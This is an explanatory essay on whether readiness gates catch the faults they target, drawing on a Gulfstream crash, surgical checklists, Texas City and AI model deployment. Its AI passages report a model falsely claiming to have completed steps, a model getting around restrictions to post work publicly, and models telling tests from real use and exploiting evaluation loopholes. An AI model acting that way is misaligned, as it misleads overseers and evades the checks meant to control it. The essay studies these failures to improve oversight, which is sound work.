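# Readiness gates before higher-risk operation, and whether they catch what they target

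## What a readiness gate is and what has to go right for it to work

A readiness gate is a check that determines whether a system may enter a state in which a fault would do more harm. On 31 May 2014, two pilots at Hanscom Field, Massachusetts, began a takeoff in a Gulfstream G-IV business jet with the gust lock on. This mechanism holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder in place while an aircraft is parked. The checklist called for the pilots to move the controls from stop to stop before takeoff, which would have revealed the lock, but they did not. The jet overran the runway and all seven people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

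Many fields use readiness gates. Operators go through one before starting up a reactor, surgical teams before the first incision, engineers before a launch, and AI developers before moving a new model from testing into use. Judging whether a gate finds faults or has become a formality involves much the same questions in each field, and the same few terms apply in all of them.

The *transition* is the move from the lower-risk state to the higher-risk one. An *entry condition* is something that must be true before the transition may happen. The rules for American power reactors define both unusually explicitly. The technical specifications in a plant's licence divide its operation into numbered modes, with mode 1 being full power. They also set "limiting conditions for operation", which specify the equipment that must work and the values that must stay within bounds in given modes. TSTF's *Increase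 Flexibility in MODE Restraints*, a 2002 proposal from an American nuclear-industry task force, quotes the rule that operators may not enter a mode while a condition that applies to it is unmet, unless the specifications would let the plant remain in that mode indefinitely with the condition unmet.

A *hold* is a decision not to make the transition yet, and a *waiver* is permission to make it even though an entry condition is not met. The reactor proposal would have written a general waiver into the rule, letting operators go up a mode with equipment out of order once they had evaluated the risk, found the move acceptable and arranged any measures needed to manage it. More often a waiver covers a single case and needs approval from specific people. *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021), a procedure at one of NASA's research centres, required the head of the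 safety branch concerned and the director of safety and mission assurance to approve any waiver that affected safety, as well as the engineering chiefs responsible for the requirement.

A gate's *target fault* is the problem it exists to find. An *escape* is a target fault that was present at the gate, went unnoticed there and became apparent later. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, reproduces a pilot's account of one. The crew interrupted the engine-start checklist to wait for fuel and missed the only item on any of their checklists that mentioned fuel. During taxi the pilot glanced at the fuel gauges and thought they looked about right, but at cruising altitude the readings were clearly not right. A fault that people find and then decide to accept is not an escape, though it may do just as much harm.

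### Checklists, reviews and interlocks

A gate can be a list, a meeting or a device. The differences matter because each form is blind in its own way.

Checklist items are usually settings with a known correct value that somebody can see or feel. Degani and Wiener describe a pilot reading each item or hearing it read, verifying or making the setting, and responding with the outcome. This reduces reliance on memory and lets two people check each other. A checklist works badly for anything that calls for judgement, and it can't catch a fault that nobody thought to list.

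In a review, people weigh evidence and reach a conclusion. NASA's definition of a flight readiness review, which the agency's *Flight Readiness Review Vehicle and Payload Experiment Criteria* repeats for student rocket teams, has a panel examine tests, demonstrations, analyses and audits to determine whether the whole system is ready to fly. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart* (2026), an order of the US Department of Energy for its more hazardous nuclear facilities, likewise requires a final report that concludes whether startup can proceed safely. Such a panel can take up questions with no single right setting: whether the staff know the procedures, or whether an odd test result matters. (Reviews have conditions of their own. In NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria*, guidance for software projects, "entrance criteria" are what engineers must complete before the review can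 begin, whereas an entry condition governs the launch itself.)

An earlier version of the DOE order adds that the review is meant to confirm independently that managers have achieved readiness, and that they should not use the review as a tool for achieving it. If managers leave it to the reviewers to find unfinished work, the review is no longer a second check.

Reviewers cannot find a fault that their evidence doesn't show. The Gulfstream had a device that was supposed to stop the throttle levers at 6 degrees of travel whenever the gust lock was on. The manufacturer used engineering drawings, without a functional test, to show that the system met the regulation, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this. When investigators later measured nine aircraft in service, the levers travelled between 18 and 24 degrees. NTSB concluded that testing or analysis would have revealed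 the discrepancy.

That device was an interlock, a mechanism that makes the transition physically impossible until an entry condition is met. American certification rules require a gust lock to give the pilot an "unmistakable warning" at the start of takeoff, which the FAA interprets as a warning that physically limits the operation of the aircraft. With the throttle limited to 6 degrees, the jet could not have gained significant speed, and the NTSB judged that this limit would most likely have prevented the accident. An interlock works without anyone having to remember it or make an unwelcome decision. But it responds only to what a linkage or sensor can register, such as the position of a handle or the pressure in a line, and it cannot distinguish a harmless exception from a dangerous one. It can also break, and someone has to test it to find out, because a broken interlock behaves like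 a working one whenever the condition is met.

### From a fault to a hold

If a target fault is present when the crew, operators or reviewers reach the gate, four things have to go right for it to lead to a hold.

A readiness gate needs an item that covers the fault. In another report that Degani and Wiener collected, mechanics working on a three-engined airliner between flights left its engine start levers in the idle position. The checklist for the first departure of the day had an item for those levers, but the shorter one for intermediate stops did not. All three crew members began the engine start without noticing the levers' position.

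Someone then has to carry out each item. Degani and Wiener cite estimates by Swain and Guttman, who studied human error in nuclear plants, that people omit about one item per 100 when a list has no way to tick items off, and three per 1,000 when it does. Over 30 items, if omissions are independent, the higher rate gives a 26% chance of skipping at least one, and the lower rate about 9%. People can also carry out an item only partly. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff*, from the American business-aviation association, has a separate category for checks in which the pilots fully moved some control surfaces but not others.

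The check also has to detect the fault. A crew can call and answer every item and still miss it, and a record of the calls and answers would look the same as one from a good check. One flight engineer answered that a hydraulic valve was closed when its switch was open; the captain then told the ground crew the same, and the tow bar broke during pushback. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some time looked at an item in the wrong position, perceived it in the right one and replied accordingly. Before Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed on takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth, the cockpit recorder picked up the proper callouts for the flaps, with less than a second between challenge and reply, but the flaps were not extended.

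Last, the finding has to lead to a hold. The pilot flying the Gulfstream probably knew that the throttle levers had stopped at about half of their usual travel, but continued the takeoff.

The chance that the gate stops a fault is the product of the chances of these steps:

P(hold) = P(covered) × P(carried out, if covered) × P(detected, if carried out) × P(hold, if detected)

The numbers in the table are invented, and serve only to show how the multiplication behaves.

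| Step | Invented chance, given the steps before it | Faults still on course for a hold, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An item covers the fault | 0.8 | 800 |
| Someone carries out the item | 0.8 | 640 |
| The check detects the fault | 0.7 | 448 |
| The finding leads to a hold | 0.9 | 403 |

The product, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, is about 0.40, so the gate fails to stop about 60% of the faults even though no single step looks bad. Perfecting one step helps less than one might hope. If training got every crew to carry out every item, the gate would stop 50% of the faults instead of 40%. To stop 90%, four equally good steps would each have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

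Each factor is conditional on the steps before it and on the fault being present. The detection factor is therefore how often pilots who make the check notice flaps that are set wrong. It is easily confused with how often pilots report the flap setting correctly. Because the flaps are nearly always right, a pilot who answers from habit without looking will report correctly close to 100% of the time. If Degani and Wiener are right about expectation, the detection rate is lower than that, since every correct setting a pilot has seen makes the next one easier to assume.

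Adding a second checker calls for the same caution. If two people each detect 70% of faults and err independently, they will both miss only 9%. Now suppose (with invented numbers again) that half of all departures are calm, with each person detecting 90% of faults, and half are rushed, with each detecting 50%. Each person still detects 70% on average, but the share that both miss rises to 13%, because both do worse on the same departures. The flight engineer and the captain with the open valve may also have been prone to the same error, since both looked at that valve on every departure and were used to finding it closed.

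### Detection rate, false alarms and the gate that never stops anything

The *detection rate* is the share of the target faults present at the gate that the gate finds. In the invented example it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45%. This leaves out the last factor, which concerns what people do with a finding. Of the 1,000 faults, the gate misses 552 and finds another 45 that people then let through. Better checks could catch more of the 552, but stopping the 45 requires firmer decisions about faults already found.

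A *false alarm* is a hold for a fault that does not exist, for instance because a sensor stuck or somebody misread a gauge. False alarms can outnumber real findings even at a gate that rarely holds up a sound case. If ten of 1,000 transitions have a target fault, a gate that stops 40% of faults will stop four. If it also holds up 2% of the 990 sound cases, it will produce about 20 false alarms, so about five in every six holds will be false alarms. People who work with such a gate have some reason to doubt its next finding, and their doubt makes a real finding less likely to lead to a hold.

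Some holds are unwelcome even though the entry condition really is unmet, so they are not false alarms. According to the reactor proposal, the rule on modes frequently delays startups, for example when a single maintenance job is almost complete. The industry objected that the hold added little safety and pushed staff to hurry their maintenance and testing, which makes mistakes more likely. The objection is fair in principle, and a count of holds cannot settle it, because frequent holds show that operators obey the rule but not that the rule identifies the conditions that matter.

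A gate that never causes a hold is even harder to interpret. Every system may be arriving in good order, or the check may be missing faults. Gust locks are nearly always off by the time a jet taxis out, so a crew that checks the controls carefully and a crew that never touches them can both complete hundreds of departures without a hold. Telling the two crews apart requires other evidence, such as a record of what each crew did or a test with a deliberately planted fault.

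Degani and Wiener argue that crews who never see a check catch a problem can come to value it less. They compare this with seat belts, which few drivers have ever needed, though they know what the belts are for. In terms of the formula, a long run without holds can reduce the chance that anyone carries out the item, and the number of holds won't show the change because it was already zero.

A gate cannot catch a fault that arises only after the transition, so such faults do not count against its detection rate. Telling them apart from escapes requires knowing the system's state at the gate. The crew's missed fuel item was an escape if the tanks were already short at engine start. If the tanks had been full and a line had begun to leak at altitude, the gauges would have shown the same shortage, but the gate would have missed nothing. Similarly, a harmful behaviour that was already in an AI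 model during testing is an escape, even if only an unusual request brings it out later. A behaviour that depends on a tool the developer connects after release is not an escape.

Some faults are also present at the gate but easier to see a little later. The Gulfstream's flight manual has the pilot confirm at 60 knots, during the takeoff run, that the elevators are free. By then, the air flowing over them should have moved the control yoke back from its forward position. The pilots' training material called for abandoning the takeoff if the yoke had not moved by 80 knots, when the aircraft still has room to stop.

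## Three answers to whether readiness gates work

People who design, run and study readiness gates give three broad answers to whether they work. The *execution view* is that a gate catches real faults as long as people carry it out in full. The *formality view* is that people tend to stop carrying it out in full and treat it as a ritual to complete after they have already decided to move to higher-risk operation. The *exposure view* is that even a perfectly executed gate tests the system under the wrong conditions, so limited use under close monitoring has to catch most of the faults.

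### The execution view: gates catch faults when people carry them out in full

Surgeons and safety researchers have argued this case at length. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist, which a team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Weiser, Haynes and colleagues (2010), in *Perspectives in quality*, explain how they designed the checklist with help from aviation.

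They start by arguing that the list works as a reminder, since it contains little that surgical teams don't already know. WHO (2009), in its manual for hospitals, notes that many theatres already follow many of the steps but few follow all of them reliably. There is wide agreement, for instance, that antibiotics should be in the patient's system before the incision, yet teams are inconsistent about giving them in the hour before it. Because teams already accept the step, they need someone to ask about it at the right moment.

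Because busy people won't sit through a long list, the designers limited theirs to "killer items", the critical steps that teams are known to overlook and that put the patient at most risk if omitted. They wanted teams to finish the list in 60 to 90 seconds in most situations. Each item also had to lead to an action, so that a team could correct any omission it found. One weakness is that the designers chose what to cover using experts' estimates, because surgery had no good records of where errors occur.

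The pauses come when an omission is still easy to fix. If nobody has given the antibiotic, the anaesthetist can give it then and the team can wait. If the patient may lose more than half a litre of blood, the manual strongly recommends placing extra intravenous lines before the incision, because this is far harder once the patient is bleeding heavily. A check the day before would leave more time to act, but the antibiotic would not be due yet and other things could change overnight.

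A fixed list also makes it legitimate to speak up. Weiser and colleagues point out that an airliner has a second pilot whose job is to catch errors, whereas an operating theatre usually has a single surgeon in charge and little cross-checking. A nurse who asks about the antibiotic unprompted may seem to doubt a colleague's competence, but not if the list requires the question at every operation. WHO also has one person, often a nurse, coordinate the checklist, and says that the coordinator "can and should" stop the team from moving on until each step is satisfactory. Manoj Kumar, a surgeon in Aberdeen who leads Scotland's national programme for reviewing deaths and complications, told MDDUS, a British medical defence organisation, that the checklist breaks down hierarchy and makes people more likely to speak up.

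*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, separates two ways the checklist might help. Prompting a timely antibiotic directly prevents infections. Better communication could indirectly reduce every kind of complication, including those that no item on the list mentions. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) had both in mind when they predicted that the list and the "associated culture changes" would reduce deaths. They reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% across eight hospitals.

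Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, makes a similar case for a gate it added for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Before the model could act through the company's internal coding tools, staff spent 24 hours testing it for signs of misalignment, meaning goals or conduct that conflict with what its developers intend. Anthropic had previously allowed internal use as soon as a version looked ready on tests run during training. It added the gate because the new model was much more capable, and it wanted to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its own systems. As in surgery, a problem found just before the transition would cause little more than a delay.

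The 24-hour check caught early forms of several problems that recurred later, such as the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps when it had not. It missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic still judged the gate "worth having" and intends to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools staff actually use. People who hold the execution view usually respond to a miss this way, by trying to carry out the gate better next time.

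### The formality view: gates turn into rituals

"Reality check for checklists", a 2009 essay in *The Lancet*, disputed press reports that credited a simple checklist for the results of the Keystone project. In that project, 103 intensive care units in Michigan cut bloodstream infections from catheters by up to 66% over 18 months. The sociologists Charles Bosk and Mary Dixon-Woods wrote the essay with the patient-safety researchers Peter Pronovost and Christine Goeschel. Pronovost and Goeschel had worked on the project, which gives their disagreement some weight.

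According to Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*, the four thought Keystone was stronger evidence for giving staff reasons to cooperate than for the power of a list. Audits with feedback put reputations at stake, and colleagues championed the change. A hospital that copies only the list should expect little from it. It may even become less safe, because managers who think they have solved a problem stop looking for it. Nichols's account of the essay for the University of Pennsylvania, *Reality Check for Checklists*, quotes its warning about "the complacency induced when an organization thinks that a problem is solved". Bosk's example was a 17-year-old girl who died in 2003 after a transplant of the wrong blood type, at a hospital that had checklists for blood type. One death isn't enough to estimate how often such lists fail, but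 it shows that having a list doesn't guarantee an effective check.

Repetition is one reason to expect decline. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one operation in 1,000 has a fault the gate is meant to catch, and that the gate catches half of these. A team that does 400 operations a year will catch one about every five years. If better preparation makes faults ten times rarer, the team will catch one about every 50 years. Better preparation will therefore make the gate seem more pointless to the people who carry it out.

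Atul Gawande, who led the development of the WHO checklist, writes in *The Checklist Manifesto* (in a passage reproduced on the blog Farnam Street) that people skip steps they remember perfectly well because "This has never been a problem before". He offers checklists as protection against this habit. On the formality view, however, people can reason the same way about the checklist itself.

Recording a check is also easier than making one. On WHO's printed form, the items for the patient's identity, the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter (a device that measures oxygen in the blood) each have a single box, marked "Yes". This makes sense because a team that finds a problem is supposed to fix it and then tick the box. But a manager who sees only completed forms will give equal credit to teams that fixed a fault, looked carefully and found none, or never looked, and not looking takes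 the least time. The designers anticipated some of this. The manual says the goal is "not rote recitation" and that the list will probably be far less effective if teams use it only in writing.

The person who runs a readiness gate is often the person who has to pass it. In *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist*, an international interview study, an American surgeon described leading the pause before incision because the surgeon could make the whole room stop. A nurse in New Zealand feared that if the surgeon raced through the pause, a nursing student who saw something going wrong would say nothing. Both have a point, since the surgeon is best able to stop the room but is also waiting to start. An anaesthetist in New Zealand reported better engagement after the anaesthetist, the surgeon and the nurse each took charge of one of the three pauses. These are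 individual opinions and don't show how common such problems are.

AI developers face the same difficulty. Anthropic's staff ran the 24-hour check, and its research leadership reviewed their recommendation before lifting the block on internal use. The reviewers may have been fair, but they belonged to an organisation that wanted to use the model.

Bosk did not think decline was inevitable. He told Nichols that anything that gets people talking about how they work is probably good, anything that makes the work mechanical is bad, and checklists "could go either way". But the essay questioned whether hospitals could expect the results that airline pilots get. It compared patient care to baggage handling, where bags of all shapes, often in poor condition, go through complicated transfers, and plenty of mistakes still happen despite checklists.

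### The exposure view: gates look under the wrong conditions

Even if a team resists all these pressures and carries out every item carefully, the gate can miss faults that appear only under the conditions after the transition, because it examines the system beforehand. This is why the Gulfstream's pilots had another check to make during the takeoff run.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour of AI models that work by themselves for hours or days, and that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. Long tasks make the mismatch worse because they give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted, and because a series of steps that each look acceptable can produce an outcome that nobody would have approved. Tests designed for short tasks may not reveal either problem.

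Even realistic tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000 (another invented figure), 1,000 test runs have about a 10% chance of showing it at least once. In a million runs of ordinary use, it would happen about 100 times. Anthropic gives rarity as one reason for what its 24-hour check missed.

An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, warns that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder. Models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This creates an evaluation gap between what tests show and what happens in use. Older gates have no close equivalent, since a gust lock on an aircraft's controls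 doesn't behave differently when a pilot checks them.

Better tests can narrow the gap, but the gate limits how far. Anthropic found a tension between restricting the new model to a few people during the test and trying it in as many settings as staff would later use it in. The restriction kept the risk low but made the test less like real use.

OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment. A developer gives a few users access, monitors the model, pauses or withdraws it if problems appear, turns those problems into new tests, and only then widens access. The company reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures its tests had missed, and that it paused use and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

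Starting small and monitoring works only if the early harm is small, noticeable and reversible. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model got around its restrictions and posted its work to a public code repository. The company closed the posting quickly, but other people had already used the idea. That did little damage; leaked credentials would have been much worse. Many transitions can't be made on a small scale. Surgery and crewed launches, for example, put lives at risk from the start. Monitoring can also miss misconduct. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases against its new safeguards, they caught considerably more than before but still missed some, all of which the company judged to be of low severity. A company that benefits from deploying its models sooner also has a reason to like this argument, so evidence from others would help.

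### Where the views agree, and four questions that divide them

The people making these arguments disagree less than the labels suggest. Weiser and colleagues write that checklists alone can't solve the problem, and that hospitals must also provide training, feedback and continued monitoring. Pronovost, a co-author of the *Lancet* essay, told Penn Today there was "no doubt" that checklists could make care safer if people used them wisely. Kocman (2018), looking back on the debate, reads the critics' main point as that checklists do not work alone. OpenAI calls testing before deployment "essential".

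All three views could be true of the same gate, because they concern different factors in the chance of a hold. The WHO checklist's designers wanted to raise the chance that someone carries out each item. On the formality view, this chance will fall over time, and the checks people still make will detect less. The exposure view concerns faults that no item covers, or that a check can't detect until the system is in use. The disagreement is over which of these losses is usually the largest, and so whether additional effort should go into training, independent observation or monitoring after the transition.

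The remedies can also interfere with each other. A team may let a doubtful system through the gate because it trusts monitoring to catch any problem later, or monitor a system less closely because it trusts the gate.

Evidence on four questions would help to decide between the views. The table gives a finding on each that would count against each view.

| Question | Against the execution view | Against the formality view | Against the exposure view |
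|---|---|---|---|
| Do people carry out the checks? | Teams with training, time and support still skip many of them | Observers see careful checks years after the gate became routine | Most escapes trace back to skipped items |
| Do outcomes improve? | Outcomes are no better where observers confirm full checks | Improvements last under ordinary, compulsory use | A gate greatly reduces harm with no change in later monitoring |
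| Does an unmet entry condition stop the transition? | Teams make every check, find the fault and go ahead anyway | People hold even when it is costly and unpopular | Most serious harm comes from faults that people knew about and accepted |
| Do tests predict behaviour in use? | Complete, careful tests keep missing serious faults that were already present | Tests predict as well after years of routine as when they were new | Test results match later behaviour, including rare and serious faults |

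On the execution view, a gate works when it is carried out in full. But if every failure counts as proof that someone did not do the full check, no evidence could count against the gate. Researchers therefore have to define a full check before they know how the operation, flight or release turned out.

Outcomes are also hard to interpret because hospitals seldom introduce a checklist by itself. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, each site had a local leader, support from its administration and information about its own deficiencies, so the improvement can't all be credited to the checklist. A disappointing result might mean that teams ticked boxes without looking, or that they looked carefully for the wrong things, and researchers can only tell which by observing the checks.

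Waiving a hold does not by itself show that the gate is a formality. WHO lets a team operate without a working pulse oximeter to save life or limb, provided its members agree on the need to proceed. A pattern of waivers that followed the schedule more closely than the patient's needs would support the formality view.

Showing that tests predict results in use well on average would not be enough to refute the exposure view. A test can predict common, minor faults accurately and still miss a rare one that does most of the harm, so common and rare faults need separate comparisons.

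## Are the checks carried out? Aircraft, operating theatres and chemical plants

The pilots of the Gulfstream that crashed at Hanscom Field had missed the control check before takeoff. NTSB investigators examined data from the plane's recorder, which had logged the positions of its control surfaces for 176 takeoffs over nine months. They found that the same two pilots had done a complete check, moving the elevators, ailerons and rudder from stop to stop, before only two of their previous 175 takeoffs. Before 16 others, they had fully moved one or two of the three types of surface. Before about 90% of the takeoffs, they had not fully moved any.

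### A check that two pilots had stopped making

A pilot who tries to move the yoke and pedals through their full travel with the lock on will feel resistance. Looking for the lock handle is less reliable. The handle is red and sits next to the flap handle, but the crew were leaving at night, when red stands out less, and pilots preparing for takeoff have many other things to look at.

The engine-start checklist included releasing the lock, and the next checklist included a control check that could reveal whether the crew had forgotten to do so. This backup also fails if pilots stop using checklists altogether. The cockpit recorder picked up no mention of any checklist in the 11 minutes between the passengers' boarding and the jet's arrival at the runway.

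One pilot had more than 11,000 flying hours and the other more than 18,000. Both had completed refresher training in September 2013, early in the period the card covers. A contract pilot who had flown with the less senior of the two several years earlier recalled that he did a complete control check before every flight, though not from a formal list. He seems to have lost the habit later.

The NTSB called the omissions intentional and habitual. It explained them as "procedural drift" (quoted in Werfelman, 2016, *Bad Habits*, Flight Safety Foundation). As the formality view predicts, crews who never see a check improve safety may start to skip it, and skipping it then becomes normal. But the two pilots were dead and had not recently flown with anyone else who could explain their reasons, so the NTSB had to rely on research about other crews.

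### What recorders showed on 143,756 flights

The NTSB could find no figures on how often other business aviation crews skipped the check, so it asked NBAA to find out. The association's team used flight recordings from 2013 to 2015. Recordings are better evidence than signed forms, which a crew can complete without doing the check. The team counted a control surface as checked only if it had moved fully in both directions, allowing for the accuracy of the sensors. The recordings show whether the controls moved, but not how attentive the pilot was.

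NBAA found that crews made only a partial check on 22,458 of the 143,756 flights (15.62%) and no check on 2,923 (2.03%). The Bedford crew were therefore very unusual in how often they made no check, but many other crews also made incomplete ones. Some of the partial checks may reflect confusion, since the team noticed that manufacturers describe the check differently.

An average of 2% could mean that nearly every crew occasionally forgets the check or that a few crews never make it. The flights came from 379 aircraft, an average of about 379 flights each, so eight aircraft whose crews never made the check could account for all 2,923 flights without one. This matters because a crew that habitually ignores its checklists is also more likely to leave the lock on, so the chance that someone makes the check when the lock is on could be well below 98%.

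The sample also covers only operators with flight-data monitoring programmes, which NBAA estimated at about 1% of business aircraft operators. Companies that choose to monitor their crews are probably more careful than average, which suggests that other operators skip checks more often, but the study cannot show this.

News of the accident seems to have changed behaviour for a while. Crews made no check at all on an average of 2.80% of flights before it and 1.47% afterwards. The monthly rate was lowest in October 2014, at 0.91%, but by the end of 2015 it had returned to 2.03%, the average for the three years. A high rate of 6.29% in January 2013 raises the earlier average a little, but without that month the average would still be about 2.6%, assuming flights were spread evenly over the months.

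The rate of partial checks did not change significantly after the accident. The share of flights with either kind of lapse was 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. The accident, which killed seven people, may have persuaded some crews to do at least a partial check before takeoff, but it did not lead to a lasting increase in complete checks.

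### Changing the lock instead of relying on the check

The NTSB also wanted a remedy that did not depend on persuading pilots. AVweb's *NBAA Concurs With NTSB On Checklist Use* reports that the NTSB asked the FAA to require a modified gust lock on every existing G-IV, to physically limit the aircraft at the start of takeoff. The NTSB also asked the International Business Aviation Council to set standards for verifying that operators use their checklists.

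The modification's large advantage is that it would protect the crews who skip checks, who need it most. Gulfstream was already working on it when the NTSB reported. The plan included a stronger guarantee about the pin that holds the handle in place, which had probably broken during the takeoff, and recurring tests to confirm that the mechanism still worked. The safeguard would therefore still depend on a check, but mechanics would do it at intervals instead of pilots doing it before each flight.

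Devices of this kind do fail. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists three airline accidents, in 1987, 1988 and 2008, in which the crew tried to take off without setting the flaps and the warning system did not alert them. It also reports that in five of the 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that were attributed mainly to crew error, the crew forgot a critical task and the associated checklist did not catch the omission.

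Pilots would still need the control check even with a better lock. The check is meant to confirm that the surfaces move freely and in the right direction, so it can reveal a jammed or wrongly connected control as well as a lock left on. The modification makes only the last of these faults much less dangerous.

### Airline crews watched from the cockpit

Airline crews, who work with more supervision than most business pilots, do better but still take shortcuts. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three large airlines. He noted every departure from written procedure he could see, however small, including 194 in the use of checklists, or about three per flight.

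Pilots at these airlines are supposed to set or check the controls in a standard sequence, then use a checklist to confirm the most important ones. In the most common deviation, with 48 cases, they skipped the sequence and worked straight from the checklist. This left no second check of the settings, and pilots could miss anything that was only in the sequence.

In another 43 cases, a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or said that an item was correct when it wasn't. In 42 cases, pilots left out items or gave incomplete or wrongly worded responses, which includes failing to announce that the list was complete. In 31 cases, they started the list at a bad moment. One captain called for a checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down at the card when both pilots should have been looking outside. In 17 cases, a pilot recited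 the list from memory.

Pilots rarely forgot a whole checklist. They failed to call for a checklist 13 times, but the other pilot suggested it in ten of those cases, so at most three checklists were missed. One of the airlines had 197 challenges and responses across its ten checklists, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots departed from procedure on well under 1% of opportunities. The lapses were spread unevenly, with two or fewer on 31 flights and between three and 13 on each of the other 29.

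The second pilot was a weaker safeguard than this low rate might suggest. The crew or someone else corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist lapses, about 14%. Across lapses of all kinds, monitoring captains pointed out 27.9% of those made by first officers who were flying, while monitoring first officers pointed out only 12.1% of those made by captains who were flying. The data cannot show whether first officers noticed fewer lapses or were more reluctant to speak.

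Some of the 194 were trivial, and a few may have been sensible responses to a busy moment. In a closer look at 31 flights, Dismukes and Berman found that 89% of lapses had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. That is reassuring about any one flight, but it means pilots seldom get feedback that would discourage such lapses.

The counts depend on one observer, who used the direction of the pilots' heads to judge where they were looking. The crews also knew he was there and had agreed to be observed, so their everyday performance may be worse.

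Dismukes and Berman call their explanations somewhat speculative. They suggest that a pilot who has run the same list many times can do it quickly and with little thought, and that reading each item feels slow and awkward, often when the crew is in a hurry. But flights running late did not have significantly more lapses, so time pressure can't fully explain them. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, who analysed 75 pilots' reports of memory failures, also argue that such errors come from the way ordinary memory handles routine tasks and do not indicate a lack of expertise. One of their four themes was the absence of a cue to prompt the action.

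### What observers saw in operating theatres

Surgical teams leave out far more of their checks. The WHO checklist has three stages: the sign-in, the time-out and the sign-out. It is compulsory in the British National Health Service, and hospitals' own audits show high compliance. Pickering and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, sent observers to 294 operations in five British hospitals to see what teams actually did.

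Teams attempted the time-out in 257 operations and the sign-out in only 26. They communicated all the information in 141 of the time-outs, had everyone present in 199 and participated actively in 187. So teams communicated all the time-out information in about 48% of all the operations, although an audit that recorded only whether a time-out took place could have reported 87%.

Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, compared two neighbouring New Zealand hospitals. One had introduced the checklist as a site in WHO's original study, and the other had fitted it into its existing practice independently. Some of the same researchers had watched operations at Auckland City Hospital in late 2010, about two years after it took part in the WHO study, and reported the results item by item in *Compliance and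 quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist* (Vogts, Hannam and colleagues, 2011).

| Operations observed | Sign-in | Time-out | Sign-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 294 in five British hospitals (Pickering and colleagues) | Not recorded | 87.4% | 8.8% |
| 100 in a New Zealand hospital from the WHO study (Hannam and colleagues) | 96% | 99% | 22% |
| 100 in a neighbouring hospital (Hannam and colleagues) | 31% | 48% | 9% |
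| 100 at Auckland City Hospital (Vogts and colleagues) | 99% | 94% | 2% |

At Auckland, staff stated the patient's identity at every sign-in, the procedure at 99% and any mention of allergies at 95%. But they asked about a difficult airway at only 26% and about the anaesthetic machine at 20%, and they checked the mark on the surgical site in 33% of the cases where it applied. During the time-out, surgeons said whether they expected any critical events 90% of the time, compared with 3% for nurses. Teams confirmed they had the right scans or X-rays 16% of the time.

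The items that staff kept checking were mostly ones that theatres had checked before WHO's list existed. But when nurses asked about the anaesthetic machine, which Auckland's anaesthesia technicians already tested in great detail, the observer noticed that they often got an abrupt answer or none. Vogts and colleagues suggest that nurses who kept getting this response became less inclined to ask.

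Staff can check a condition without asking the formal question about it. They formally verified that the surgeon was available at only 23% of sign-ins, yet they nearly always told each other this before anaesthesia began. Observers who score the spoken list can therefore underestimate how much checking goes on, just as paper records can overestimate it.

Some checks came too late to work as a gate. Teams at Auckland completed the sign-in before giving any drugs in 79% of cases, and the time-out before the incision in 90%. A team that finds a problem after the incision can still respond, but can no longer decide not to start. The whole theatre team stopped what it was doing and took part in only 15% of time-outs.

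One problem with the sign-out is that it has no obvious moment. The time-out has to be done before the incision, but the sign-out only has to be done at some point before the surgeons leave. At Auckland it fell mainly to nurses, who were also finishing the instrument count. It may also feel less urgent because the patient has come through the operation, even though staff can use it to pass on concerns about recovery and catch a mislabelled specimen.

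*Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review covering 13 studies of compliance, found much the same pattern elsewhere. In eight of the studies, teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations. Completion ranged from 28.4% to 85% across the nine studies that measured it, and in the study with the highest figure, direct observation found an accuracy of only 54%. Sign-out rates ranged from 2% to 47%. In places, the gap between what hospitals documented and what observers saw was more than 30%. Since staff tend to behave better when watched, the true gap may be wider.

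### A missing review at Texas City

People can skip an entire gate, not just individual items in it. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance when a tower overfilled and released flammable liquid, which exploded. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured. The refinery had a procedure for a safety review before startup, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had carried out the review, because the coordinator responsible did not know when the procedure applied.

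The review would have required someone to confirm that people who weren't needed for the startup had left the area. All those who died were contractors working in or near trailers close to the unit. A review might not have led to an evacuation, since a hurried team could have signed the form without moving anyone. In this case, though, the review was never started, because the person who should have started it did not know that it applied.

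### Is poor use a failure of the gate?

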